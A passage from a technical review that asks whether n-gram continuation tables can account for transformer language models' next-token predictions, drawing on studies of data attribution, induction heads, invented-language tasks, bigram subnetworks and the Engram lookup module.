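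*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. The changed text needn't be the only cause, and the behaviour needn't disappear. The paper classes an earlier study, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar and others, 2022), as observational despite its title. Causal estimates from observational studies depend on accounting for everything else that could affect both the counts and the predictions.

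### Tracing and estimating influence

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed ways to connect an output with training text that need less. OLMoTrace, which Liu describes in his dissertation, searches the full training data of the OLMo models while the user waits. For each position in a response, it finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the training data. It discards runs inside longer ones and displays documents that contain the remaining runs. The runs it selects average 10.4 tokens.

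Searching the training text for matches is useful for checking where a claim or phrase might have come from, but a match only proves that the text was available to the model in training. A ten-token phrase could occur in thousands of documents, so removing the matched one might not change the model's output. The model could also have put together a common phrase without storing it whole.

Influence estimates come closer to the causal question. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues used a method that compares gradients, which are lists of numbers describing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. For a training document $d$ and a test question $x$, the estimate is

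$$\text{influence}(d, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla \ell_i(d) \cdot \nabla \ell_i(x)$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the relevant phrase at the $i$-th of $k$ saved points in training. The product is positive when a training step that lowers the loss on the document would also lower it on the question.

Documents containing both phrases of a pair had more estimated influence than documents containing only the answer phrase. Influence was largest for TriviaQA, smaller for MMLU and smallest for translation, the same order as the correlations. This gives some support to a causal reading of the correlations. However, the method estimates each document's effect from small training steps, without training a model that leaves the document out, and it used only 50 randomly chosen documents per question.

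Counterfactual memorisation directly measures the effect of leaving text out of training. It is the difference in performance on an example between models trained with it and models trained without it. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues point out that this requires retraining for each piece of text, so most such studies use small models or small datasets.

### Training again on edited text

Nadkarni and colleagues save computation by repeating only part of training. They start from a saved checkpoint, edit the documents the model would receive next, and train on the edited batch. They keep everything else the same so they can compare the result with the original next checkpoint. For example, to test whether a model learns France's capital from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France", they could edit those documents so that the two words no longer appear together.

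They applied this to factual knowledge, gender bias about professions, and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. The results support the link between which words occur together and what models learn, but the usual ways of finding relevant documents didn't fully explain the models' abilities or biases. One limitation is that text from before the checkpoint has already affected the model.

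The clearest demonstration with next-token predictions uses Olmo-3-7B. After most of its general training, this model goes through a stage called mid-training on a selected mixture of text. "Okay" opens 83% of the mixture's artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mixture and trained the model on it, using the same checkpoint, data order and random seed as for the unedited version.

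They then started the models' answers to mathematics problems with a full stop, two line breaks and "Chicken". The model trained on unedited text tended to predict continuations such as "Little" and the beginning of "McNugget". The model trained on edited text predicted a comma followed by "let" or "so", as if it were about to solve the problem. With this opening, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on unedited text. The model trained on edited text still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts.

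Since only the text differed, the edit must have caused the change. Editing phrases also worked. A model trained on a mixture with "step by step" replaced by "duck duck goose" reached 17% accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose", compared with 6% for the model trained on unedited text. These experiments use a much larger model than Nguyen's, but the edited patterns occur throughout the mixture, so the results don't show what a single document contributes.

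Removing a pattern had a less consistent effect. After "okay" was removed from the mid-training text, the probability of "Okay" after the full stop and line breaks fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves, the model still continued with a comma and "let" or "so", and was as accurate as with "Chicken". The opening had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model had probably learned these continuations from earlier text.

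A table built only from the edited mixture would match the fall in "Okay" but would have no row for what follows "Okay". A table that gives later text more weight could match both results, because the edited text would outweigh earlier text in the row for the line breaks, while the row for "Okay" would contain only earlier text and stay the same. The tables in the studies above count all training text equally, regardless of when the model was trained on it.

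## Prompts on which training-continuation tables fail

A continuation table fails when the right continuation depends on information that appears only in the prompt, because the table is complete before anyone writes the prompt. It also fails when nobody has written the right continuation before.

### Copying a made-up name

Suppose the prompt is "Brimzel the dog was tired. That night, Brim", and the tokenizer splits "Brimzel" into "Brim" and "zel". In the training text, "Brim" comes before tokens such as "stone" but never before "zel", so the table's row for "Brim" gives "zel" a probability of zero. A transformer will probably repeat the name from the start of the prompt. If it gives "zel" a probability of 0.95, the total variation distance between its prediction and that row is at least 0.95. Choosing among Nguyen's rules in hindsight wouldn't help much, because they all use training counts.

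This kind of copying is known as induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes it to particular attention heads, which are units that carry out attention side by side within a layer. In the simplest version, two heads work together:

1. In an early layer, one head passes information about each token to the position after it. The position of "zel" now holds the information that "Brim" came just before.
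2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Brim" searches for positions where the previous token was "Brim", and finds "zel".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "zel" as the next token.

The training table sometimes has the right continuation but gives it too little weight. In an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), GPT-2 continues a lone "N" with common endings such as "athan" or "ancy", as expected from training counts. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

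There is good evidence that induction heads cause this behaviour, at least on artificial text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching them off in three models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting invented token sequences. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way of using the prompt. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

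Real induction heads can be more flexible than the three steps suggest. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows mathematically that the same circuit can give some weight to partial matches, much as smoothing does for n-gram tables, with exact counting as the extreme case. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model reading ordinary prose, positions following a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as those following a one-token match. The classic one-token version accounted for less than 2% of attention. Copying may therefore matter at only a few positions in ordinary prose, although a head's share of attention doesn't measure its effect on predictions.

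### Adding a table of the prompt

A defender of tables could reply that we only need a second table, which counts what followed each token in the prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that such tables can match transformers quite well on artificial languages. Each language came from a random machine with up to 12 states, where the current state determines which symbols can come next, and each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language. Training counts are of little use here because the test languages never appeared in training and the same symbols follow different rules in every language.

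These are the average total variation distances between a 12-layer transformer's predictions and four alternatives:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| Prompt counts combined by a small neural network | 0.16 |
| 3-gram counts from the prompt | 0.21 |
| A machine inferred from the prompt | 0.31 |
| The true language | 0.36 |

A two-layer transformer was closer to 2-gram counts (a distance of 0.20) than to 3-gram counts (0.25). In an eight-layer model, Akyürek and colleagues also found a head that attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, as counting 3-grams in the prompt requires.

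The distance of 0.36 understates how well the transformer learned the language, because it covers only the first 100 symbols of each test, when the prompt has revealed little about the language. Over whole tests, which average 382 symbols, a transformer trained on the same number of examples was 0.20 from the true language. It is fairer to compare the transformer with the inferred machine, which had the same prompt to work from, but the transformer was still closer to the 3-gram counts than to that machine.

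*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) combines a prompt table with infini-gram for ordinary English. Its system, Induction-Gram, finds the longest exact match in the training corpus and the longest in the prompt. If the longer of the two exceeds about eight tokens, it uses the continuations from that source, or from the prompt if the two tie. Otherwise, it searches the prompt for similar passages and weights their continuations by similarity.

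In one example prompt, the writer has submitted a paper to the "international conference on learning representations", mentions "another international conference on deep learning", and then writes "I chose international conference on". In the training corpus, "information" follows "international conference on" in 18 of 30 cases. Counting exact matches within the prompt gives a tie between "learning" and "deep". The similarity search, which compares longer passages, gives "learning" a weight of 0.98 and "deep" 0.76.

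Kim and colleagues measured how often each method's top prediction was the actual next token in three collections of text:

| Method | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, exact matches | 37.0% | 19.6% | 32.6% |
| Prompt only, similar passages | 42.7% | 28.3% | 38.5% |
| Infini-gram, 10.3 billion tokens | 20.1% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Induction-Gram, 10.3 billion tokens | 43.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
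| Infini-gram, 383 billion tokens | 33.5% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Induction-Gram, 383 billion tokens | 49.4% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 62.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

These figures measure accuracy on existing text, not how often a table agrees with Llama-2. They give some support to another possible reply, that a larger training corpus would fix the failures. On the Pile, adding the prompt table raised accuracy by 15 points with the smaller corpus but only 1.1 with the larger one. On FineWeb, it slightly reduced accuracy with the larger corpus.

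However, the larger corpus is the Pile's own training portion, so it closely resembles the Pile's test text. On BabyLM, the prompt table still added 15.9 points. An infini-gram table built from just 18.9 million tokens of BabyLM text scored 39.0% there, more than the table built from 383 billion tokens of the Pile, so the kind of text matters as well as the amount. Even a very large corpus may not contain a newly invented name.

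Prompt tables use the same counting method as training tables, but they count text that didn't exist during training. A prompt table that matches the transformer's prediction of "zel" after "Brim" therefore doesn't show that training continuations can match a transformer. Deleting training documents could change the training table's row for "Brim", but not the prompt table's.

The transformer could in principle learn training counts in advance and recall them, but it has to find the continuations in a new prompt as it reads. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to a variable in a computer program, which can hold any value. An induction head can repeat a pair of words that never appeared side by side in training. One general copying procedure covers every pair of tokens in Nguyen's vocabulary, while a fixed table would need about a billion entries to do the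 same, even if it ignored all the text between the pair's two occurrences.

### Tasks in invented languages

Copying can't solve a task whose answer appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such tasks by describing invented languages and asking for text in them. The paper argues against the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, can explain everything a language model does.

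They used GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B, OLMo-2-32B and Llama-3-70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. Llama was a base model, trained only to predict text. They ran Qwen with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each of the five set-ups produced 50 outputs per task.

One group of tasks tested whether models just repeat unusual material from the prompt. Each prompt listed rare pairs of letters, then asked for a story either in ordinary English or in a language built from those pairs. After the researchers removed material such as repeated instructions, the median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's stories was 0.2% in ordinary English and 57% in the constructed language. The shares were 0.6% and 71% for OLMo, and 2% and 63% for Qwen with thinking. Llama's share was close to zero for both kinds of story.

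Another group of prompts called for an irrelevant extra verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. Adding an instruction that the extra verb be unrelated in meaning made the two verbs less similar in all five set-ups. This goes against the tendency of neighbouring verbs in English to have related meanings.

The translation tasks were the hardest. One used letters and involved about 15 rules. The other used digits and punctuation and involved about 17. For example, the digit version of "Her mother's cat was happy" is "354075608095!" followed by a hyphen. The answer breaks down like this:

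- 354 is "her": 3 for a pronoun, 5 for female and 4 for possession.
- 756 is "mother's": 7 for a parent, 5 for female and 6 for possession.
- 8 is "cat".
- 95! is "was happy": 9 for "to be", 5 for the past tense and the exclamation mark for a positive emotion.
- The zeros are spaces.

The scores below average a measure of exact matches with one of closeness to the correct answer, where 1 is perfect:

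| Set-up | Letter translation | Digit translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with thinking | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Qwen without thinking | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| OLMo | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Every set-up did better than random strings on the letter task, but so would copying the original sentence, which shares a name and parts of the verbs with the answer. The digit task is better evidence because the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. On that task, Qwen with thinking had a median score of 0.65 out of 1 for overlapping character sequences, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking also produced some exactly correct translations, which would be very hard to do by luck.

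### What the training corpora predicted

Zimmerman and colleagues used infini-gram to check whether training text could have supplied the answers. They searched eight corpora, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for 19 strings taken from the prompts and answers or closely related to them. The only match was a paraphrase of one rule, that zero stands for a space, which appeared on unrelated pages about embroidery software and email links.

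They then tested 12 versions of the translation prompts, some of which already included part of the answer. A corpus gave the highest probability to a token found somewhere in the remaining answer in only one case, and that token was not the correct next one. Infini-gram tables built from these corpora would therefore fail on the translation tasks.

Only OLMo's training data is public, so the other models may have learned from text outside these corpora. The check compared the tables with correct answers, not with the models' next-token distributions. Since most translations were wrong, the check doesn't measure how far the tables were from the models' predictions.

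The study reports a correlation of 0.626 between two measures of how ordinary the example answers look, neither of which is about performance. One is the average number of characters per token, which is higher for familiar text because tokenizers give common strings their own tokens. The other is the length of the match that infini-gram found in the corpora.

Zimmerman and colleagues say only that the tasks' order of difficulty is "suggestively similar" to their order by characters per token. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.89 across the seven tasks. But the tasks used different scoring methods, so the order of difficulty partly reflects the scoring. The order by length of match, a more direct measure of overlap with training text, fits the order of difficulty less well. If the pattern holds, it would suggest that unfamiliar output makes tasks harder for these models but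 not impossible.

The defender's replies are weaker here, because anyone can invent another language that even a larger corpus would not include. A prompt table can even make the predictions worse. In one version of the letter task, the prompt contains the verb "gjyqazkqw", where "-qw" marks the past tense. The target language uses "-jx" for the past and "-qw" for the future, so the correct form is "gjyqazkjx". A prompt table that matches the stem "gjyqazk" would predict "qw", which changes "spoke" to "will speak".

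More abstract keys could fix this. The prompt supplies the information needed to fill a row for "past tense in the target language" with "-jx". But to use that row, a system has to recognise the verb, identify its tense in the first language, and switch to the rules of the second. The final lookup is trivial by comparison, so the repaired table is mainly an interpreter for grammatical rules that stores the endings in a table.

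### Distant and paraphrased text

Sometimes the training table has the right row, but the words needed to find it are too far apart in the prompt. Suppose a story describes a dog as tired, and the prompt ends 200 tokens later with "the dog". In the toy corpus, "the dog" occurs only before "ate", so the longest match gives "ate" a probability of 1. A transformer that uses the earlier description would probably favour "slept".

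A rule that keeps "tired" and "dog" and skips everything between them would find a better row, but choosing that rule is hard. With 200 earlier tokens, there are 200 ways to keep one, 19,900 ways to keep two and about 1.3 million ways to keep three. A larger corpus provides more rows but doesn't help to choose between them. A neural network could choose, but the prediction would then depend mostly on the network rather than the table.

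A prompt table can use a repeat from far back in the prompt if the wording is exact, but it can't match a paraphrase. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that transformers have separate heads for these two cases. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as with "Brimzel". Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the word's meaning.

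The tests used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and lists of ten words followed by the same words in another form, such as an English translation. In Llama-2, replacing the output of the concept heads with their average output lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect exact copying. Doing the same to the token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia were less clear.

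With its 32 strongest token heads disabled in this way, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "In many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression. An exact prompt table is a reasonable model of the token heads, but it has no equivalent of the concept heads.

If a table used meanings as keys, a French word and its English translation could share a row, but the entries would have to change too. When a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", the English word may not appear anywhere in the prompt, leaving no continuation to copy. The table would have to return a meaning instead of the tokens that followed, and another process would have to express that meaning in the right language.

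Abstract keys can also make the explanation circular, as with nearest-neighbour tables. Kim and colleagues trained their similarity model to treat two passages as similar when a large language model makes similar next-token predictions for them, so the network's predictions help define the table's rows.

### Answers that must be worked out

Tables also can't store the answers to every arithmetic problem once the numbers get long. A large table could list all 810,000 additions of two three-digit numbers, but there are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ additions of two ten-digit numbers, millions of times more than the number of tokens in the largest corpora above. The GSM8K results with nearest-neighbour tables suggest that retrieving similar problems doesn't help much.

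A much smaller table is enough if it is part of a procedure. Adding one column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so a table of all the combinations has only 200 rows. With this table, a program can add two numbers of any length by working from right to left and passing on the carry. It would be misleading to call the program a lookup, even though every digit of the answer comes from the table, because it has to use the carry it has just computed to choose the next row.

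This suggests judging a repaired table by how much of its computation goes into storing and retrieving continuations. If most of it does, describing the system as a table is still informative. If most of it goes into constructing the key or deciding what to look up next, the table is just one component of a different computation. The boundary isn't sharp, since even infini-gram has to compute which suffix to use. But shortening a context until it matches is a fixed and very simple step, unlike translating between two invented grammars.

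A table might match the individual steps of written-out reasoning much better than an answer given straight away. A model that first writes "7 plus 6 is 13, carry 1" has turned part of a long calculation into a sum that appears many times in training text. Qwen scored about twice as high on the digit task with thinking as without it, but Zimmerman and colleagues didn't test whether a table could predict the steps.

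### What post-training adds

Some post-training, the further training that chatbots receive, uses ordinary examples, such as requests paired with good answers. A defender of the table approach could add these examples to the training table.

A table of the original training text isn't enough for chat prompts, because chat formats mark the start of each turn with special tokens that ordinary web pages don't contain. If such a marker is the last token before the answer, infini-gram finds no match for any suffix of the context and falls back on overall token frequencies, so its first prediction would be the same for every question. Later tokens should be easier to predict because the answer itself provides some context. This fits the finding by Wang, Dravid and colleagues that reinforcement learning changed predictions most at the first two tokens of an answer.

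Reinforcement learning is harder to represent in a table. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores aren't continuations, and the answers may never have appeared in the original training data. Researchers could record the answers and give high-scoring ones more weight, but the table would then consist of the model's own outputs.

The invented-language study is weak evidence about how much post-training matters for such tasks. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that post-training helps models give more weight to meaning when it conflicts with familiar wording. They report a correlation of 0.71 between overall performance and thinking mode, and the same figure for fine-tuning. But only one of the five set-ups used thinking mode, so the first correlation shows only that this set-up ranked first. Similarly, the second shows only that Llama,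 the one model without fine-tuning, ranked last. The models also differ in size, training data and design, any of which could explain these rankings. Llama did follow some of the instructions, so at least part of this ability seems to come from learning to predict text.

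## Evidence of stored continuations inside transformers

A table can match a transformer's predictions even if the transformer contains nothing resembling a table. Researchers test whether trained transformers store continuations by reading their parameters, switching off parts of the model, or building a table into it and seeing what changes. Theorists have also worked out what a transformer could store in principle.

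### A transformer that works as an n-gram table

For every n-gram model, there is a transformer that gives exactly the same probabilities, as Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*. One of their constructions uses n − 1 attention heads. With two tokens of context, it handles "the tired dog" roughly as follows:

1. One head attends only to the last position and copies "dog". Another attends only to the position before it and copies "tired".
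2. The network combines the two copies into a signal that stands for "tired dog" and nothing else.
3. The output parameters for that signal are the logarithms of the probabilities in the table's row. Turning these scores into probabilities gives "slept" 2/3 and "barked" 1/3.

Each head in step 1 must put all its attention on the position it copies. In one version of the proof, Svete and Cotterell score each position by its distance from that one, so the right position scores 0 and all the others score −1 or less. The sparsemax function then gives all the attention to the top position, because it leads by at least 1. Ordinary transformers use softmax, which always gives every position some attention, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

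The construction also needs a separate signal for every possible context. Nguyen's vocabulary allows about a billion two-token contexts, so a real model couldn't reserve a signal for each, let alone for longer contexts.

More importantly, the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them or favors them over other parameters that predict the text equally well. It applies to tables of random numbers as much as to tables of English, so it isn't evidence of what a transformer trained on English has learned.

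The experiments by Svete and colleagues with artificial n-gram models tested whether training does find such solutions, using 50,000 strings from each model. In some of these models, every row of the table was independent of the others. In the rest, all rows came from a shared set of parameters, so similar contexts had similar continuations. The scores below are KL divergences over whole strings, where lower is better, and "counting" means n-gram counts with smoothing:

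| Rows | Run length | Symbols | Counting | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| Independent | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| Related | 8 | 64 | 25.7 | 9.5 |
| Related | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 |

The table in the first row covers runs of six symbols from an alphabet of eight, so it has only about 33,000 full contexts, yet the transformers learned it very badly. When the tables had related rows, the transformers did much better than counting on the larger tables and slightly worse on the smallest. Sparse attention helped the transformers a little, as the proof suggests it might, but extra layers and heads helped more.

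These languages were artificial, but English is surely closer to the case with related rows, since text about tired dogs and text about tired cats continue in similar ways. A transformer trained on English may therefore learn what contexts have in common more readily than each separate row.

### Tables in the parameters of very small models

In a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, we can calculate the table from the parameters without running any text. Each token's vector goes straight to the output, where it adds a fixed score to every possible next token. Multiplying out the parameters for all tokens gives a bigram table with one row per token, made of scores instead of counts.

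An attention head adds further scores that depend on an earlier token. If "dog" attends to "tired" and the head then raises the score of "slept", the model has learned the skip-trigram "tired … dog slept", a pattern of three tokens with an optional gap after the first. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) extracts bigram and skip-trigram tables from the weights of small attention-only transformers.

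The final scores of such a model are a sum, so subtracting one term shows exactly what the model would predict without it, and nothing needs to be switched off.

Even here, the skip-trigrams depend on one another, unlike the entries in a table of counts. The head passes on the same scores for "tired" whichever token attends to it. If "cat" attends to "tired" as strongly as "dog" does, "slept" gets the same boost after both, even if the training text never mentions a tired cat. In larger models, each layer works on the output of the layers before it, and feed-forward layers add steps that we can't simply multiply out.

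### Corpus statistics in the early parameters

Another approach is to derive a transformer's parameters from its training text. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) does this for the start of training. The proof covers attention-only transformers whose parameters begin at or near zero, trained on the whole dataset at each step with a constant learning rate. Under these conditions, the largest term in each update depends only on simple statistics of the text, and the other terms are small enough to ignore for a limited number of steps.

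Three statistics are enough to describe all the parameters:

- The bigram statistic measures how often one token directly follows another.
- The interchangeability statistic measures whether two tokens tend to follow the same tokens. In the toy corpus, it links "dog" with "cat" because both follow "tired".
- The context statistic measures how often one token appears anywhere before another. In children's stories, it links "fish" with "pond".

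For a token $i$ and a possible next token $j$, the bigram statistic is

$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of $i$ and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The second term centres the row so that its entries add up to zero. In the row for "dog" in the toy corpus, the entries for "barked", "slept", "ate" and each of the other seven words are in the ratio 33 : 13 : 3 : −7. They rank the words in the same order as the continuation table, but they are scores, not probabilities. The factor $P(i)$ also makes the entries larger for common tokens.

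The output parameters contain only the bigram statistic and grow in proportion to the number of training steps. The parameters that determine what attention passes on combine the bigram and context statistics, and grow with the square of the number of steps. The parameters that determine where the model attends combine all three statistics and grow with the fourth power. This fits the order of the training phases, in which models first match tables of what followed short runs of text.

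Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer attention-only model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the predicted and actual parameters using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions. With a low learning rate, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

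By then, the loss in the faster run had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, a perplexity of about 210. The theory therefore fits a model that still predicts children's stories very poorly.

Pythia models have feed-forward layers, and their parameters don't correspond directly to pairs of tokens. Im and colleagues fed each token by itself into the 1.4-billion-parameter version and recorded the vectors that each layer produced. They then compared the relationships between tokens in these vectors, and in the attention parameters, with the predicted relationships. The match was strong in nearly every layer early in training, except for attention in the first layer. It then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. The comparison ended at step 512 of about 143,000.

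The analysis gives good evidence that next-token counts shape a transformer's parameters at the start of training. But even then, the parameters mix statistics from the whole corpus rather than listing contexts and their continuations. One of these, the interchangeability statistic, lets a model apply what it has learned about one word to another, which an exact table can't do.

It is easier to see what replaces these early statistics in an artificial language. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from a random grammar. The grammar builds each sentence as a tree by expanding hidden symbols into groups of two or three. One tree shape alone allows about $10^{16}$ sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

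In this language, the transformers first learned counts of pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, using only their first few layers. Later in training, the middle layers came to represent the hidden symbols highest in the tree, and the layers after them used this information to refine the prediction.

### Neurons and subnetworks for word pairs

Some part of a finished model could still contain statistics learned early in training. Voita and colleagues (2023) reported neurons (single units in a feed-forward layer) that respond to particular n-grams. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, describe these neurons as activating for specific tokens and promoting the tokens that tend to come next. These neurons occur in every layer.

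Such a neuron resembles a row in a continuation table, with the token that activates it as the context and the tokens it promotes as the continuations. However, researchers have to change or remove the neuron to find out how much a prediction depends on it, because observing that it is active isn't enough.

Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest part of a trained model that makes bigram predictions by itself. They trained a mask, which sets some of the model's parameters to zero and leaves the rest at their trained values. Training favoured masks that kept few parameters and made the model's predictions match a bigram table. They never masked the vectors for input and output tokens.

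All the Pythia and GPT-2 models tested, which had 70 million to 1 billion parameters, contained subnetworks that approximated a bigram table's predictions. The measure of fit was the correlation between the log-probabilities that the subnetwork and the bigram table gave to the actual next tokens. For Pythia 1B, the best subnetwork reached 0.987, compared with 0.632 for the full model. A subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters, not counting token vectors, reached 0.959.

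The fit stopped improving at around 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the full model. A complete bigram table for 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries, so the subnetwork and the token vectors must hold a heavily compressed version. The first feed-forward layer contained more of the subnetwork's parameters than any other.

Chang and Bergen then switched off only the subnetwork. The model's loss rose sharply, and its text became incoherent, repeating one common token. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen parameters in each layer had almost no effect.

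They also trained masks to preserve the full model's predictions with as few parameters as possible. In Pythia 1B, one of these masks kept 0.93% of the parameters, including 38% of the bigram subnetwork. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Switching off the parameters kept by such a mask did about as much damage as switching off the bigram subnetwork.

The removal experiment is strong evidence that these parameters matter, but their importance may not come from storing word pairs. If the model had lost only its bigram table, it should still have been able to use longer contexts. Instead, it repeated a single token, which suggests that it lost something more basic. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer sharply changes the numbers at each position, from representing the current token to representing the next one, and that the subnetwork reproduces much of this change.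 Later layers probably rely on this change whatever the context length.

The search may also create the behaviour it is supposed to find, because the mask has a trainable switch for every parameter it covers. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high correlations even in models with random parameters, particularly when they inserted the token vectors from a trained model. Without those vectors, the fit was worse than in trained models, so training does contribute something. But a high correlation alone doesn't prove that a model had organised those parameters into a bigram table.

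In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched the bigram table best at around training step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to it. Reaching the same correlation later in training took more parameters. A subnetwork of 500,000 parameters had a correlation of about 0.95 at step 4,000 and 0.92 at the end. A transformer's predictions can therefore move away from a table while parts of the model still closely match it.

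### Looking up facts

Facts about individual people seem the most likely place to find a stored table, because one person's details rarely follow from another's. A team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They switched off parts of the model to narrow the task down to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. These layers could reliably find the sport from the two tokens of an athlete's name, but the team couldn't explain how.

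They then argued that pure memorisation may have no ordinary explanation. Explaining a network's steps usually means finding meaningful intermediate results, such as an edge in a picture, which the network can use across many examples. In pure memorisation, by definition, nothing shared between examples helps with the answer. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help identify Donovan Mitchell's team. The intermediate results can then only be arbitrary mixtures of individual cases, and the only complete explanation is a list of every input with its output.

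Any neuron can be described as a lookup table. In a network that recalls which sport an athlete plays, one neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network adds up many such tables so that the right sport gets the highest total. But Google DeepMind points out that the same description fits any network on a finite set of inputs, including one that recognises edges and generalises well. The description is therefore not evidence that a network memorised anything.

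The argument also depends on the task being pure memorisation, and recalling real facts rarely is. An athlete's surname gives some information about their sport, and most English plurals follow a rule, though "children" doesn't. The team expects shared features to explain the part of a task that follows rules of thumb, leaving only the exceptions unexplained. They mention tracing answers to training data as another option, which would explain why a model gives an answer but not how it produces it.

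Even a perfect table of athletes and sports would store facts rather than continuations. The model could have learned each fact from many different sentences, and could use it after wordings that never occur in the training text.

### Engram: a transformer with learned tables

Instead of searching for a table inside a transformer, researchers can add one and see what it takes over. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. At a few layers of the network, it does the following:

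1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens and converts each run into several row numbers with a fixed formula. Different runs can share a row.
2. It reads those rows from large tables. Each row is a list of learned numbers.
3. It compares the result with the network's current numbers for that position, which also reflect earlier text. The comparison gives a gate between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the retrieved numbers by the gate, processes them slightly, and adds the result to the network's numbers.

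Training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the model, so they aren't counts and can contain anything that helps prediction, including what a phrase means.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Such models have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. One model had 72 selectable experts in each block, while the other had 55, plus 5.7 billion parameters in Engram tables. Both used the same number of parameters per token.

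| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The larger gains on reasoning are surprising for a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary transformers use their early layers to piece together familiar phrases. In an example from earlier research, a model takes about six layers to recognize "Wales" as part of the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". A lookup could do this at once and free those layers for other work.

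Converting the numbers from each layer directly into predictions showed that the early layers of the Engram model, which has lookup tables, were closer to its final predictions than the early layers of a model without tables were to its own. The Engram model's fifth layer also most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without tables. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best at the second layer and helped less at deeper layers.

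The tables supplement the model's computation but don't replace it. In experiments that held total size fixed, loss was lowest when the tables got 20% to 25% of the parameters that a model doesn't use on every token. Giving them much more made the model worse.

*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) tests whether the extra parameters alone explain such gains. It reports that a version keyed on single tokens contributed little, so the benefit seems to come from runs of several tokens. In image generators, however, *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) finds that most of the effect comes from the added pathway through the network, and only a little from what the table has learned. That may not hold for language, where short runs of tokens repeat far more exactly than patches of a picture.

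### What happens without the tables

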